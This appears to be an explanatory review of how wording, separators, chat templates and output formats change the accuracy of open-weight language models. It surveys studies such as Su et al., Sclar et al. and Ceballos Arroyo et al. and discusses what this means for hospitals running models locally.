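# How small changes in instructions and prompt format alter the accuracy of open-weight language models, and what that means for clinical use

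## How instructions reach a language model, and why hospitals use open-weight ones

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train it on a very large amount of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, solved examples, the patient's case and the question. A model is prompt-sensitive if its answers tend to change when somebody alters the prompt without changing the question. Prompt sensitivity matters in medicine because two doctors can describe the same patient to the same model in slightly different words and get different diagnoses.

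Most experiments on this problem use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Many papers call these models "open-source". Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o run on servers that the company or its partners control, and customers send their text there.

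### A clinical prompt in full

The prompt below follows the layout of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. The entries in italics describe the chat template, which is the set of model-specific markers that separate the system instruction, the user's text and the model's reply.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Chat template | *a marker for the start of the prompt, then one that opens the system instruction* |
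| System instruction | You help doctors in an urgent care clinic. Use only the facts in the case. |
| Chat template | *a marker that ends the system instruction, then one that opens the user's turn* |
| Few-shot example | Case: A 30-year-old woman has a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. Most likely diagnosis? A. Migraine. B. Bacterial meningitis. C. Sinusitis. D. Tension headache. Answer: B |
| Patient case | Case: A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for 3 days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex with someone else while travelling. He has type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump. Temperature 37.2 °C, pulse 81. No sores, no rash, no flank pain. Urine: white blood cells, no blood, negative culture. Most likely cause? |
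| Answer options | A. Chlamydia trachomatis. B. Systemic lupus erythematosus. C. Mycobacterium tuberculosis. D. Treponema pallidum. |
| Output format | Reply with one letter and nothing else. |
| Chat template | *a marker that ends the user's turn, then one that opens the model's reply* |

Whoever deploys the model writes the system instruction, and the doctor who types in the case may never see it. The few-shot example, a solved case that shows the model what is wanted, is adapted from *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025). Here it is in the same user turn as the real case. The testing program lm-evaluation-harness can also use *chat templates* to present each example as an earlier exchange, with the letter B as the model's previous reply. The two layouts have the same words but different markers.

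The patient comes from a MedQA question, shortened here, and the right answer is A. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions, 12,723 of them in English with four options each. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 questions with expert labels, and each asks for a yes, no or maybe to a research question, based on a study's abstract without its conclusion. Much of the evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from these three datasets, though they differ somewhat from ward work and are no longer very hard. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and found mean scores of 78% on MedQA and 66% on MedMCQA.

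### From the prompt to an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of calculation, in which every position takes in information from the positions before it. At the last position it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3.1. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If z(A) is the score of the token "A", then

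p(A) = exp(z(A)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

In an invented example, the scores for A, B, C and D are 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.8. Counting only those four letters, A has a probability of 49% and D has 40%, so the answer is A, chlamydia. Changing "Most likely cause?" to "What is the most likely cause?" raises the score for D by 0.3. D now has 48% and A has 43%, so the answer becomes syphilis. If A had started with a score of 6.0, the same edit would have lowered its probability from 95% to 94% and left the answer unchanged. In any prompt, changing a token can shift all the scores that follow it, and a small shift can change the answer when two options are already close.

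A small change in the prompt has more chances to alter a longer reply. The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next one from the longer sequence, so one different word early on can lead to a different line of argument. Many systems also choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

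The model processes template markers in the same calculation as the rest of the text. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Developers train a chat model on conversations with one particular set of markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message. Raschka, in *why prompt templates matter*, points out that smaller mistakes, such as a stray line break or a start marker that the software inserts twice, change the tokens but leave the text looking almost identical on screen.

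A model's official chat template does not always give the most accurate answers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six models on 200 mathematics questions, with one solved example in each prompt, and all six scored lower with their chat template than with no template. The test was small and did not cover medicine, and omitting the template's markers is different from using the wrong ones, but the result is a reason to measure the effect for a given model and task instead of assuming its direction. The markers also change what a model writes when a request has no right answer. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models asked for a metaphor about time mostly produced rivers and weavers with the template, and a much wider range without it, including mirrors, currency and shadows.

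### The kinds of change

A change of wording makes the same request in different words, such as "Give only the letter of your answer" instead of "Reply with one letter and nothing else". It counts as meaning-preserving only if every clinical fact and the question stay the same, so shortening the case by leaving out the insulin pump would not qualify. A change of role adds or removes a statement of who the model is supposed to be, such as "You are an experienced urologist".

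A change of order rearranges parts of the prompt, for instance by listing the solved examples in a different sequence or putting chlamydia at D. Reordering the options doesn't change the medical content of the question. The order of the options in MedQA carried no information, because Jin and colleagues shuffled the options of the American questions and deleted one wrong option at random.

Separators are the characters between the parts of a prompt, such as the colon after "Answer", the full stop after an option letter, or a line break. The output format is the form of reply the prompt asks for, such as a single letter, a paragraph of reasoning, or a structured JSON record that other hospital software can process. Changes to the output format are hard to study because they can alter both the model's choice and the chance that a scoring program recognises a correct choice.

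Edits to a prompt can greatly change a commercial model's results. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested three commercial models on 103 chest radiographs, using three prompts: a standard prompt, a version that added step-by-step reasoning about each device, and a single short paragraph without rules. GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes, the share of tubes present that it reported, was 0.32 with the short prompt and 0.80 with the step-by-step one. Its sensitivity for feeding tubes ranged from 0.24 to 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.54 to 0.73 for feeding tubes) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview (0.47 to 0.59) varied less. No prompt was best for every device. The short one raised both GPT-4o's and Gemini's sensitivity for Swan–Ganz catheters, which run into the pulmonary artery.

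A higher sensitivity for GPT-4o may only mean that the model reported more tubes overall, including where there were none. Chance also affects the GPT-4o figures, because Güzel and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default. When they ran the standard prompt three times on 50 images, GPT-4o's answers about breathing tubes agreed across the runs with a kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

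### Why hospitals run models themselves

Commercial models are also sensitive to prompts, so hospitals that choose open-weight ones mostly do so for other reasons, most often privacy. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* that cloud services pose persistent problems under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and that running a model on the clinic's own machines avoids sending patient data out. Hospitals could instead remove names and other identifiers before sending the data, but this is laborious. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute Chinese hospitals' preference for local installation to this difficulty and to government policy. Researchers who use MIMIC, a large American collection of de-identified hospital records, similarly sign an agreement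 not to pass the records to third parties, which rules out many commercial services.

*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened to its staff in March 2025. The platform ran Llama 3.2 Vision 90B (90 billion parameters) on a single Nvidia H100 graphics card. Two months after opening, it had 322 registered users. Of the 91 who completed a survey, 44% reported saving at least half an hour a week. Staff used it for letters, translations and summaries, and those in health care also used it for decision support.

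Open-weight models usually carry no licence fee, but running them can still cost more than using a public cloud service. Grünig and colleagues put their own cost at about €150 per million tokens, roughly ten times the public cloud price, and regard the difference as the price of keeping control of the data. A hospital can reduce the cost by using a smaller model. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports that one Swiss hospital, which had little computing power and could not send its records elsewhere, tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French clinical documents. Results for small models are therefore still relevant, even though far larger models exist.

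The last reason is that a hospital with access to a model's parameters can customise it by training it further on the hospital's own records. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a further-trained version of the open-weight Mixtral 8×7B wrote better discharge notes than the other configurations tested, although quality fell as cases grew more complex.

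Whether a hospital loses accuracy by choosing an open-weight model depends on the task and the model. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Buckley, Crowe and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B listed the correct diagnosis in 49 of 70 difficult published cases and GPT-4 in 45, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was already more than a year old by then. In a 2026 study of radiology reports, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, the open-weight models did worse than the commercial GPT-5.3 Chat.

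### What the hospital then has to decide

A hospital that runs its own model must make many technical choices that a commercial provider would otherwise make, starting with the model version. The name "DeepSeek-R1" covers a model with 671 billion parameters and a series of much smaller ones, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the large model's output. Among ten Chinese hospitals of different ranks, Lv and colleagues found versions with 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters in use, at an estimated yearly cost of 100,000 yuan for the cheapest and over 2 million for the largest. (One of the paper's affiliations is a company that sells such systems.) Somebody who tested a prompt on "DeepSeek-R1" may have used any of these versions. But a hospital can keep the model file it tested for as long as it likes, whereas Güzel and colleagues could pin only one of their three commercial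 models to a fixed snapshot.

Prompt templates change between generations of the same model family. Gemma 3 and earlier models have no place for a system instruction, so Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* advises putting it at the start of the user's first message. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new markers, a dedicated system turn, and a token inside that turn that switches on step-by-step reasoning. If the system instruction is left empty, the Llama 3 template inserts a default one but the Llama 4 template does not, according to the course lesson *llama 4 prompt format*.

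Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 90-billion-parameter model like Magdeburg's takes up about 180 gigabytes, and the H100 card there has 80. The model is still too large for the card at 8 bits but fits at 4. The alternative is to keep part of the model in the computer's slower main memory. Warner and colleagues found that 8-bit versions did about as well as the originals on medical tests, while 4-bit versions consistently lost some accuracy.

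Finally, the hospital chooses the serving software, which loads the model, applies the template, and sets the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. Two installations of the same model can differ in any of these settings, and would then process the same typed question under different conditions.

Hospitals publish little about these choices. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek installations in 48 of them. Of these installations, 35 were intended to help with diagnosis. The hospitals did not name the version for 32 of the 58. They mentioned an assessment before launch for 21, but never gave the method or the test data. No announcement listed sensitivity to prompts among the risks.

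## One separating character, model rankings and model size

The smallest prompt edit that researchers have studied at length is changing the single character that separates few-shot examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and New York University (2025) tried 30 separators: a line break and 29 symbols such as the comma, the hash sign and the ampersand. They tested four open-weight models from 2024, all trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main tests were MMLU (general and professional knowledge, with four answer options), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

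The invented prompt below follows the layout of the MMLU test, with one solved example and a line break as the separator.

```
Which vitamin prevents scurvy?
A. Vitamin A
B. Vitamin C
C. Vitamin D
D. Vitamin K
Answer:B
Which organ produces insulin?
A. Liver
B. Spleen
C. Pancreas
D. Kidney
Answer:
```

With an ampersand as the separator, the sixth line becomes "Answer:B&Which organ produces insulin?" and nothing else changes. All the text goes into the user's turn of the chat template. The testing program then uses option-probability scoring, which compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

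| Model | Best MMLU score | Worst MMLU score | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |

Gemma's worst score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The ±23% variation given in the paper's abstract is the full distance between Qwen's best and worst scores, not 23 points in either direction. The figure is slightly too small because the paper's summary of the results does not account for the dollar sign's score.

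The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest of the 30 scores, so a single separator can make it large even when the other scores are close together. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma had a spread of 16 points, but 29 of the separators gave between 79% and 81%, and only the question mark gave 65%. Llama 3.1 70B's scores on that test, by contrast, were scattered from 35% to 75%. On ARC-Challenge, the four spreads were only 2 to 10 points.

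Su and colleagues also conclude that the choice of separator can put any model in first place, but their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. When the three small models all get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B can come first only if its rivals get a worse separator than it does, which would be an unfair comparison. Qwen's lead over Llama still depends heavily on the separator. It is 17 points with an exclamation mark and half a point with a line break.

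The scores are low overall, perhaps partly because the models were scored on the probabilities of the four answer letters. A chat model often starts its reply with a sentence, so the letter probabilities at the start of the reply may not reflect the answer it would have given. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored Qwen3 8B by option probability on 320 artificial questions, and accuracy fell from 94.7% without the chat template to 58.1% with it. Su and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, on its written replies and found an even larger spread of 46 points. But they had to write their own program to extract the answers after the standard one failed, and misread replies could account for some of that spread.

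### Naming the separator, and other remedies

The simplest remedy was to add a line at the top of the prompt saying that the questions and answers below are "separated by" the character used. This raised the average score across the 30 separators for each of the three models tested. The gains ranged from 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge) to 28 points (Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, from 30% to 58%).

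Even when the extra line raised average accuracy, it did not always make the model less sensitive to the choice of separator. The accuracy gap between the best and worst separators narrowed for four pairings of model and test and widened for at least four others. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 points to 46 because the extra line helped a lot with most separators but very little with the underscore.

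Su and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on public conversations, once in the normal way and once with random separators in place of the line breaks in the chat template. They report that the random separators didn't help. But after normal training, the model's MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 separators, so there was hardly any sensitivity for the random separators to remove. The paper has no scores for this model before training, so it is unclear whether the training made the model steady or it was steady already. A hospital that trains a model on its own records would need to know whether training reduces this sensitivity.

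Other training methods look more promising for changes of wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models on several phrasings of each instruction and looked at how each phrasing would change the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging them, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh's methods resolve these conflicts by keeping the direction that most phrasings agree on. In models whose parameters were all open to change, this nearly halved the variation on individual questions at little cost in accuracy. (Su and colleagues had trained only a small add-on to the model.)

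Sadrieh also found that 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the specific combination of phrasing and question. A phrasing that helps on one question can hurt on another, so the prompt with the best average may be the wrong one for a given patient.

### FormatSpread and the older models

Formatting had produced larger swings two years earlier. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a program that searches many equivalent formats for the best and worst. It generates the formats with a set of rules that take a prompt such as "Passage: … Answer: …" and vary the capital letters, the colon, the spacing and the style of any numbering, but not the words.

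Running every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread uses a multi-armed bandit method, which chooses what to test next from the results so far. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of the uncertainty in that estimate. At each step it draws one plausible accuracy per format from these estimates, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's estimate. It uses half of the evaluations to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 scored answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread on average. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of 4 points.

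Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across models was 7.5 points, and Llama 2 13B had a spread of 76 points on one task. With 320 formats, Llama 2 70B (quantized to 4 bits) had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. Testing additional formats can widen the measured spread but can't narrow it, so spreads from studies with different numbers of formats aren't directly comparable. The Llama 2 models also had no chat training, so a hospital would be unlikely to use them.

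In one task, models had to identify which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the 4% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

Changing the format also changed model rankings. If either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least 2 points under another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. This is better evidence than the claim that any model can be put first, because each comparison used the same format for both models.

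Sclar and colleagues also could not find a good format by making small changes one at a time. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as expected by chance.

### Why a separator can matter

One possible cause is training data. Line breaks separate items in much text, so a model may have learned to treat them as boundaries. Su and colleagues counted five separators in a public collection of training conversations, and line breaks made up 67% of the occurrences. But developers used that collection to train a different model, OLMo 2. The count also doesn't explain why the exclamation mark, which isn't commonly used to divide lists, was the best separator on MMLU for three of the four models.

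Tokenization may also contribute. A tokenizer can join a symbol to the letters after it, so "&Which" may become different tokens from "Which" at the start of a line. The model would then receive a slightly different question as well as a different separator. Su and colleagues didn't test this separately.

The researchers did test attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an artificial task in which it had to find a key in a list and give the value next to it. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The score for the correct key's influence was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. The researchers computed this score by removing pieces of the input and measuring how the output changed, so it measures which text affected the answer and only indirectly where attention went. A model that finds the right key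 will depend on it more, whatever made it succeed, so the result is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't establish it.

Other work asks why the effect of a small edit doesn't fade inside the model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) follows an edit through the layers using an approximate upper limit:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δ log p is the change in the log-probability of the answer token, Δh is the resulting change in the model's internal state at a given layer when the prompt is edited, and g measures how strongly the answer depends on that state. In the later layers g shrinks, but Δh grows enough to keep the limit from getting close to zero. An upper limit shows only that a large change is possible. Some of the models, including GPT-2, were also very old.

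Sclar and colleagues have more direct evidence that a prompt's format still affects the model's internal state when it starts to answer. They recorded the internal state of Llama 2 7B just before its first output token and used a separate classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task. Tasks where the formats were easier to distinguish tended to have larger spreads, although the correlation was moderate (0.42).

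### Are larger and newer models steadier?

Su and colleagues write that larger models are no less brittle, but they compared only one pair of models. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the spread fell slightly on MMLU (from 18 points to 16) and by more than half on ARC-Challenge (from 5.8 to 2.6). It rose only on CommonsenseQA, from 29 to 40. Results from older models give their claim more support. In an experiment that Sadrieh reviews, the chat version of Llama 2 70B varied slightly more across prompts than the 7B version, and its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

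A broader comparison suggests that the answer depends on the kind of edit. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests in several ways. For each kind of edit, the table shows the largest fall in accuracy it caused, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests. "Added characters" are spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

| Model | Added characters | Typos and altered spacing | Paraphrase |
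|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |

The largest model in each open-weight family was less affected by added characters than the smallest, although Qwen3 8B did much worse than Qwen3 4B. Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than Llama 3.1 70B but the same size, lost 4 fewer points. Typos hurt nearly every model about equally, including the commercial ones. Even so, a single kind of edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between models with almost the same score.

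Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found a clearer benefit from size. They compared 50 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on five formats that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They split each model's score for the correct option into the effects of combinations of words in the question, then measured how much these effects changed between formats, on a scale from 0 to 2. The effects generally changed less in larger models within a series, in models with instruction training, and when prompts included at least one solved example. But even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.27. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

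Among small models, size poorly predicts how much accuracy varies with the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no significant correlation between size and spread on any of five tests. When judging whether a film review was positive, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had a spread of 8 points and Mistral 7B had one of 50. For models that also process images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the larger Qwen2.5-VL varied less across formats than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma 3 varied more.

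These results may not carry over to the largest open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 at its full 671 billion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even with a similar number of active parameters, and suggest that a new format may send the same question through different parts of the network. The mixture-of-experts models they tested were much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and Brittlebench includes none of the three. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and the mixture-of-experts model GLM-4.5-Air, and found no significant difference between prompts, but it compared only two and measured how well the models followed instructions while reasoning.

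There is even less clinical evidence. Nobody appears to have published a test that gives large current models such as DeepSeek-R1 671B, Kimi or gpt-oss the same clinical cases and changes only the format. The closest study is *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, which tested models including DeepSeek-R1 671B, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B on brain MRI reports. DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity rose from 73% with free-text findings to 90% with structured findings plus clinical information, but the second prompt contained facts that the first lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* also tested gpt-oss 120B, but with only one prompt, which the researchers had developed on Llama 3.3 70B.

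Smaller models have been tested more closely on clinical tasks. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models three prompts for finding symptoms in 1,000 short patient complaints from Wuhan. They scored the models on F1, which combines missed symptoms and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. For Qwen3, the F1 gap between the best and worst prompt shrank steadily with size, from 0.22 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 8 billion and 0.05 at 14 billion. Gemma 3 showed no such trend, with gaps of 0.32 at 1 billion, 0.07 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 12 billion. The prompts differed in their instructions and examples, which is a much bigger change than a different separator.

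*Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (Shin, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing format alone. It presented the same ten clinical measurements as plain sentences, as a table or with special marker tokens, and reported that the markers substantially changed both the accuracy and the stability of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The test set had only 122 people. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) was devoted to prompt sensitivity in medicine, but even it relied on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older medical models such as BioBERT.

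## Twelve clinicians' instructions tried on seven open models

Few clinicians would think about separators, but anyone who uses a language model has to write an instruction. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals write their own instructions for the same tasks and compared the results. This early clinical test used seven models from 2023. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what a hospital would get today. The design is still useful because clinicians, rather than a program, wrote the different wordings.

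### The writers and the tasks

The researchers hired twenty people, including physicians, surgeons, nurses, medical writers and consultants, from countries such as the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. For every task, each person received a description, the expected output and a made-up clinical note, and wrote an instruction in English. The only rule was that the instruction had to make the model return a valid label or a list. The participants never saw the models' responses, so they couldn't use them to revise their instructions.

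The researchers discarded all of a writer's work if that person left tasks unfinished or wrote poor instructions, such as ones that missed the goal of the task. Twelve writers remained. Hospitals don't screen writers this way, so instructions written there may vary more than these did. But a doctor who gets a strange answer can reword the question and try again.

There were ten classification tasks, each with two possible answers, and six extraction tasks, in which the model had to list items from a note.

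| Tasks | Records per task |
|---|---|
| Classification: does the patient have obesity, asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes? (4 tasks) | 507 |
| Classification: does the patient abuse alcohol, abuse drugs, speak English, make their own decisions, have a history of abdominal surgery or bowel obstruction? (5 tasks) | 86 |
| Classification: will this intensive care patient die in hospital? | 160 |
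| Extraction: medications | 251 |
| Extraction: medical problems, tests, treatments (3 tasks) | 256 |
| Extraction: drugs, from a collection about side effects | 202 |
| Extraction: evidence of coronary artery disease | 514 |

The paper calls the twelve instructions for each task semantically equivalent. But the writers worked from a task description and did not reword a shared sentence, so their instructions could differ in meaning too. The two instructions below are invented and do not come from the study:

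> Does this patient currently drink more than the recommended weekly limit? Answer "met" or "not met".

> Check the record for alcohol abuse. Answer "met" if you find any evidence of it, otherwise "not met".

The alcohol task comes from a 2018 competition on selecting patients for clinical trials. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) gives the task's criterion as current alcohol use above the recommended weekly limits. A patient who gave up heavy drinking ten years ago should get "not met" under the first instruction but could get "met" under the second. A clinician might reasonably write either instruction, and a model that answers them differently has made no mistake. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues reviewed the instructions for quality but do not report checking that all twelve had the same meaning, so some of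 the variation they measured may come from differences in meaning.

### From a long note to a score

The researchers limited each run to 2,048 tokens, including the instruction and the reply, and most notes were longer than that. They split each long note into chunks and ran the model on every chunk separately. In the classification tasks, they counted a note as positive if the model classified at least one chunk as positive. In the extraction tasks, they combined the lists from all the chunks.

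The classification rule can magnify a small effect of wording. Suppose a patient without asthma has a note of ten chunks, and the model wrongly flags 2% of such chunks under one instruction and 5% under another. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, under the first instruction and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, under the second. A longer instruction also leaves less room for the note, which could change where the note is split.

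Other rules give a single chunk less weight. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, combined the highest and the average probability across a note's n chunks:

P = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here c is a constant that the researchers tuned for each task. The more chunks a note has, the more the average counts.

Counting a note as positive based on a single chunk is especially problematic for two of the trial-selection tasks. Karystianis, Florez-Vargas and colleagues (2019) explain in *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials* that the competition assumed patients spoke English and could make their own decisions unless the record indicated otherwise. The only sign that a patient speaks no English may be a phrase in one chunk. If "met" is the positive answer, a "met" from any other chunk can override that evidence.

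Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used option-probability scoring for the classification answers, applying it to the first token of the reply with labels such as "present" and "absent" instead of letters. This avoids unreadable replies and random variation between runs. But a doctor would see only the written reply, which may differ from the scored answer, and the researchers list this as a limitation. For the extraction tasks, the models wrote out lists that a program then had to read, so some of the variation there may come from formatting.

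The measure for classification was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The measure for extraction was F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct items in the model's list, FP is the number of wrong items in it, and FN is the number of items it missed. If a note mentions ten drugs and the model lists eight, six of them correct, F1 is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 0.67. The researchers accepted only exact matches. If the reference answer is "aspirin", "aspirin 81 mg" counts as one wrong item and one missed item. An instruction that leads a model to add doses could therefore lower F1 without making the list less useful to a doctor.

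### How much the instruction mattered

For the same task and model, the best and worst instructions differed by up to 0.6 AUROC in classification and 0.4 F1 in extraction. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, the worst instruction in the classification task with the largest gap scored 0.4 or less, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The largest spreads are also the figures most affected by chance, so the table uses standard deviations across the twelve instructions. It shows each model's results from the paper, averaged over the ten classification tasks and the six extraction tasks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

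| Model | Medical training | Mean AUROC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.2 | No | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.23 (0.07) |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | No | 0.85 (0.10) | 0.30 (0.05) |
| Clinical Camel 13B | Yes | 0.59 (0.10) | 0.27 (0.09) |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | No | 0.76 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.06) |
| Asclepius 7B | Yes | 0.74 (0.09) | 0.30 (0.03) |
| Alpaca 7B | No | 0.53 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| MedAlpaca 7B | Yes | 0.64 (0.08) | 0.27 (0.05) |

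Some of the tasks had very few patients in one of the two classes. Karystianis and colleagues count only three patients among the 86 test records who met the alcohol criterion, and three who met the drug criterion. On each of these tasks, one such patient determines a third of the AUROC, and moving that patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by 0.33. Spasic and colleagues warn that with so few cases nobody can tell a chance result from a significant one. The largest standard deviation in the study, 0.24 for Llama 2 13B, was on the decision-making task, where only three or four patients were unable to decide for themselves.

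Small groups can't explain all of the variation, though. On the tasks with 507 records, the standard deviation was 0.18 for Asclepius on obesity, 0.15 for Asclepius on coronary artery disease, and 0.15 for Llama 2 7B on asthma. Asclepius averaged 0.45 on obesity, so under some instructions it must have ranked patients with obesity below those without. These results are better evidence of prompt sensitivity than the headline spread of 0.6.

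Mistral was much steadier on the same four tasks, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05, and it was also the most accurate model in classification. However, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, a more recent paper on medical records, found that higher accuracy does not guarantee stable answers when the wording changes. Mistral's results in extraction were mediocre and fairly variable.

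### Did medical training help?

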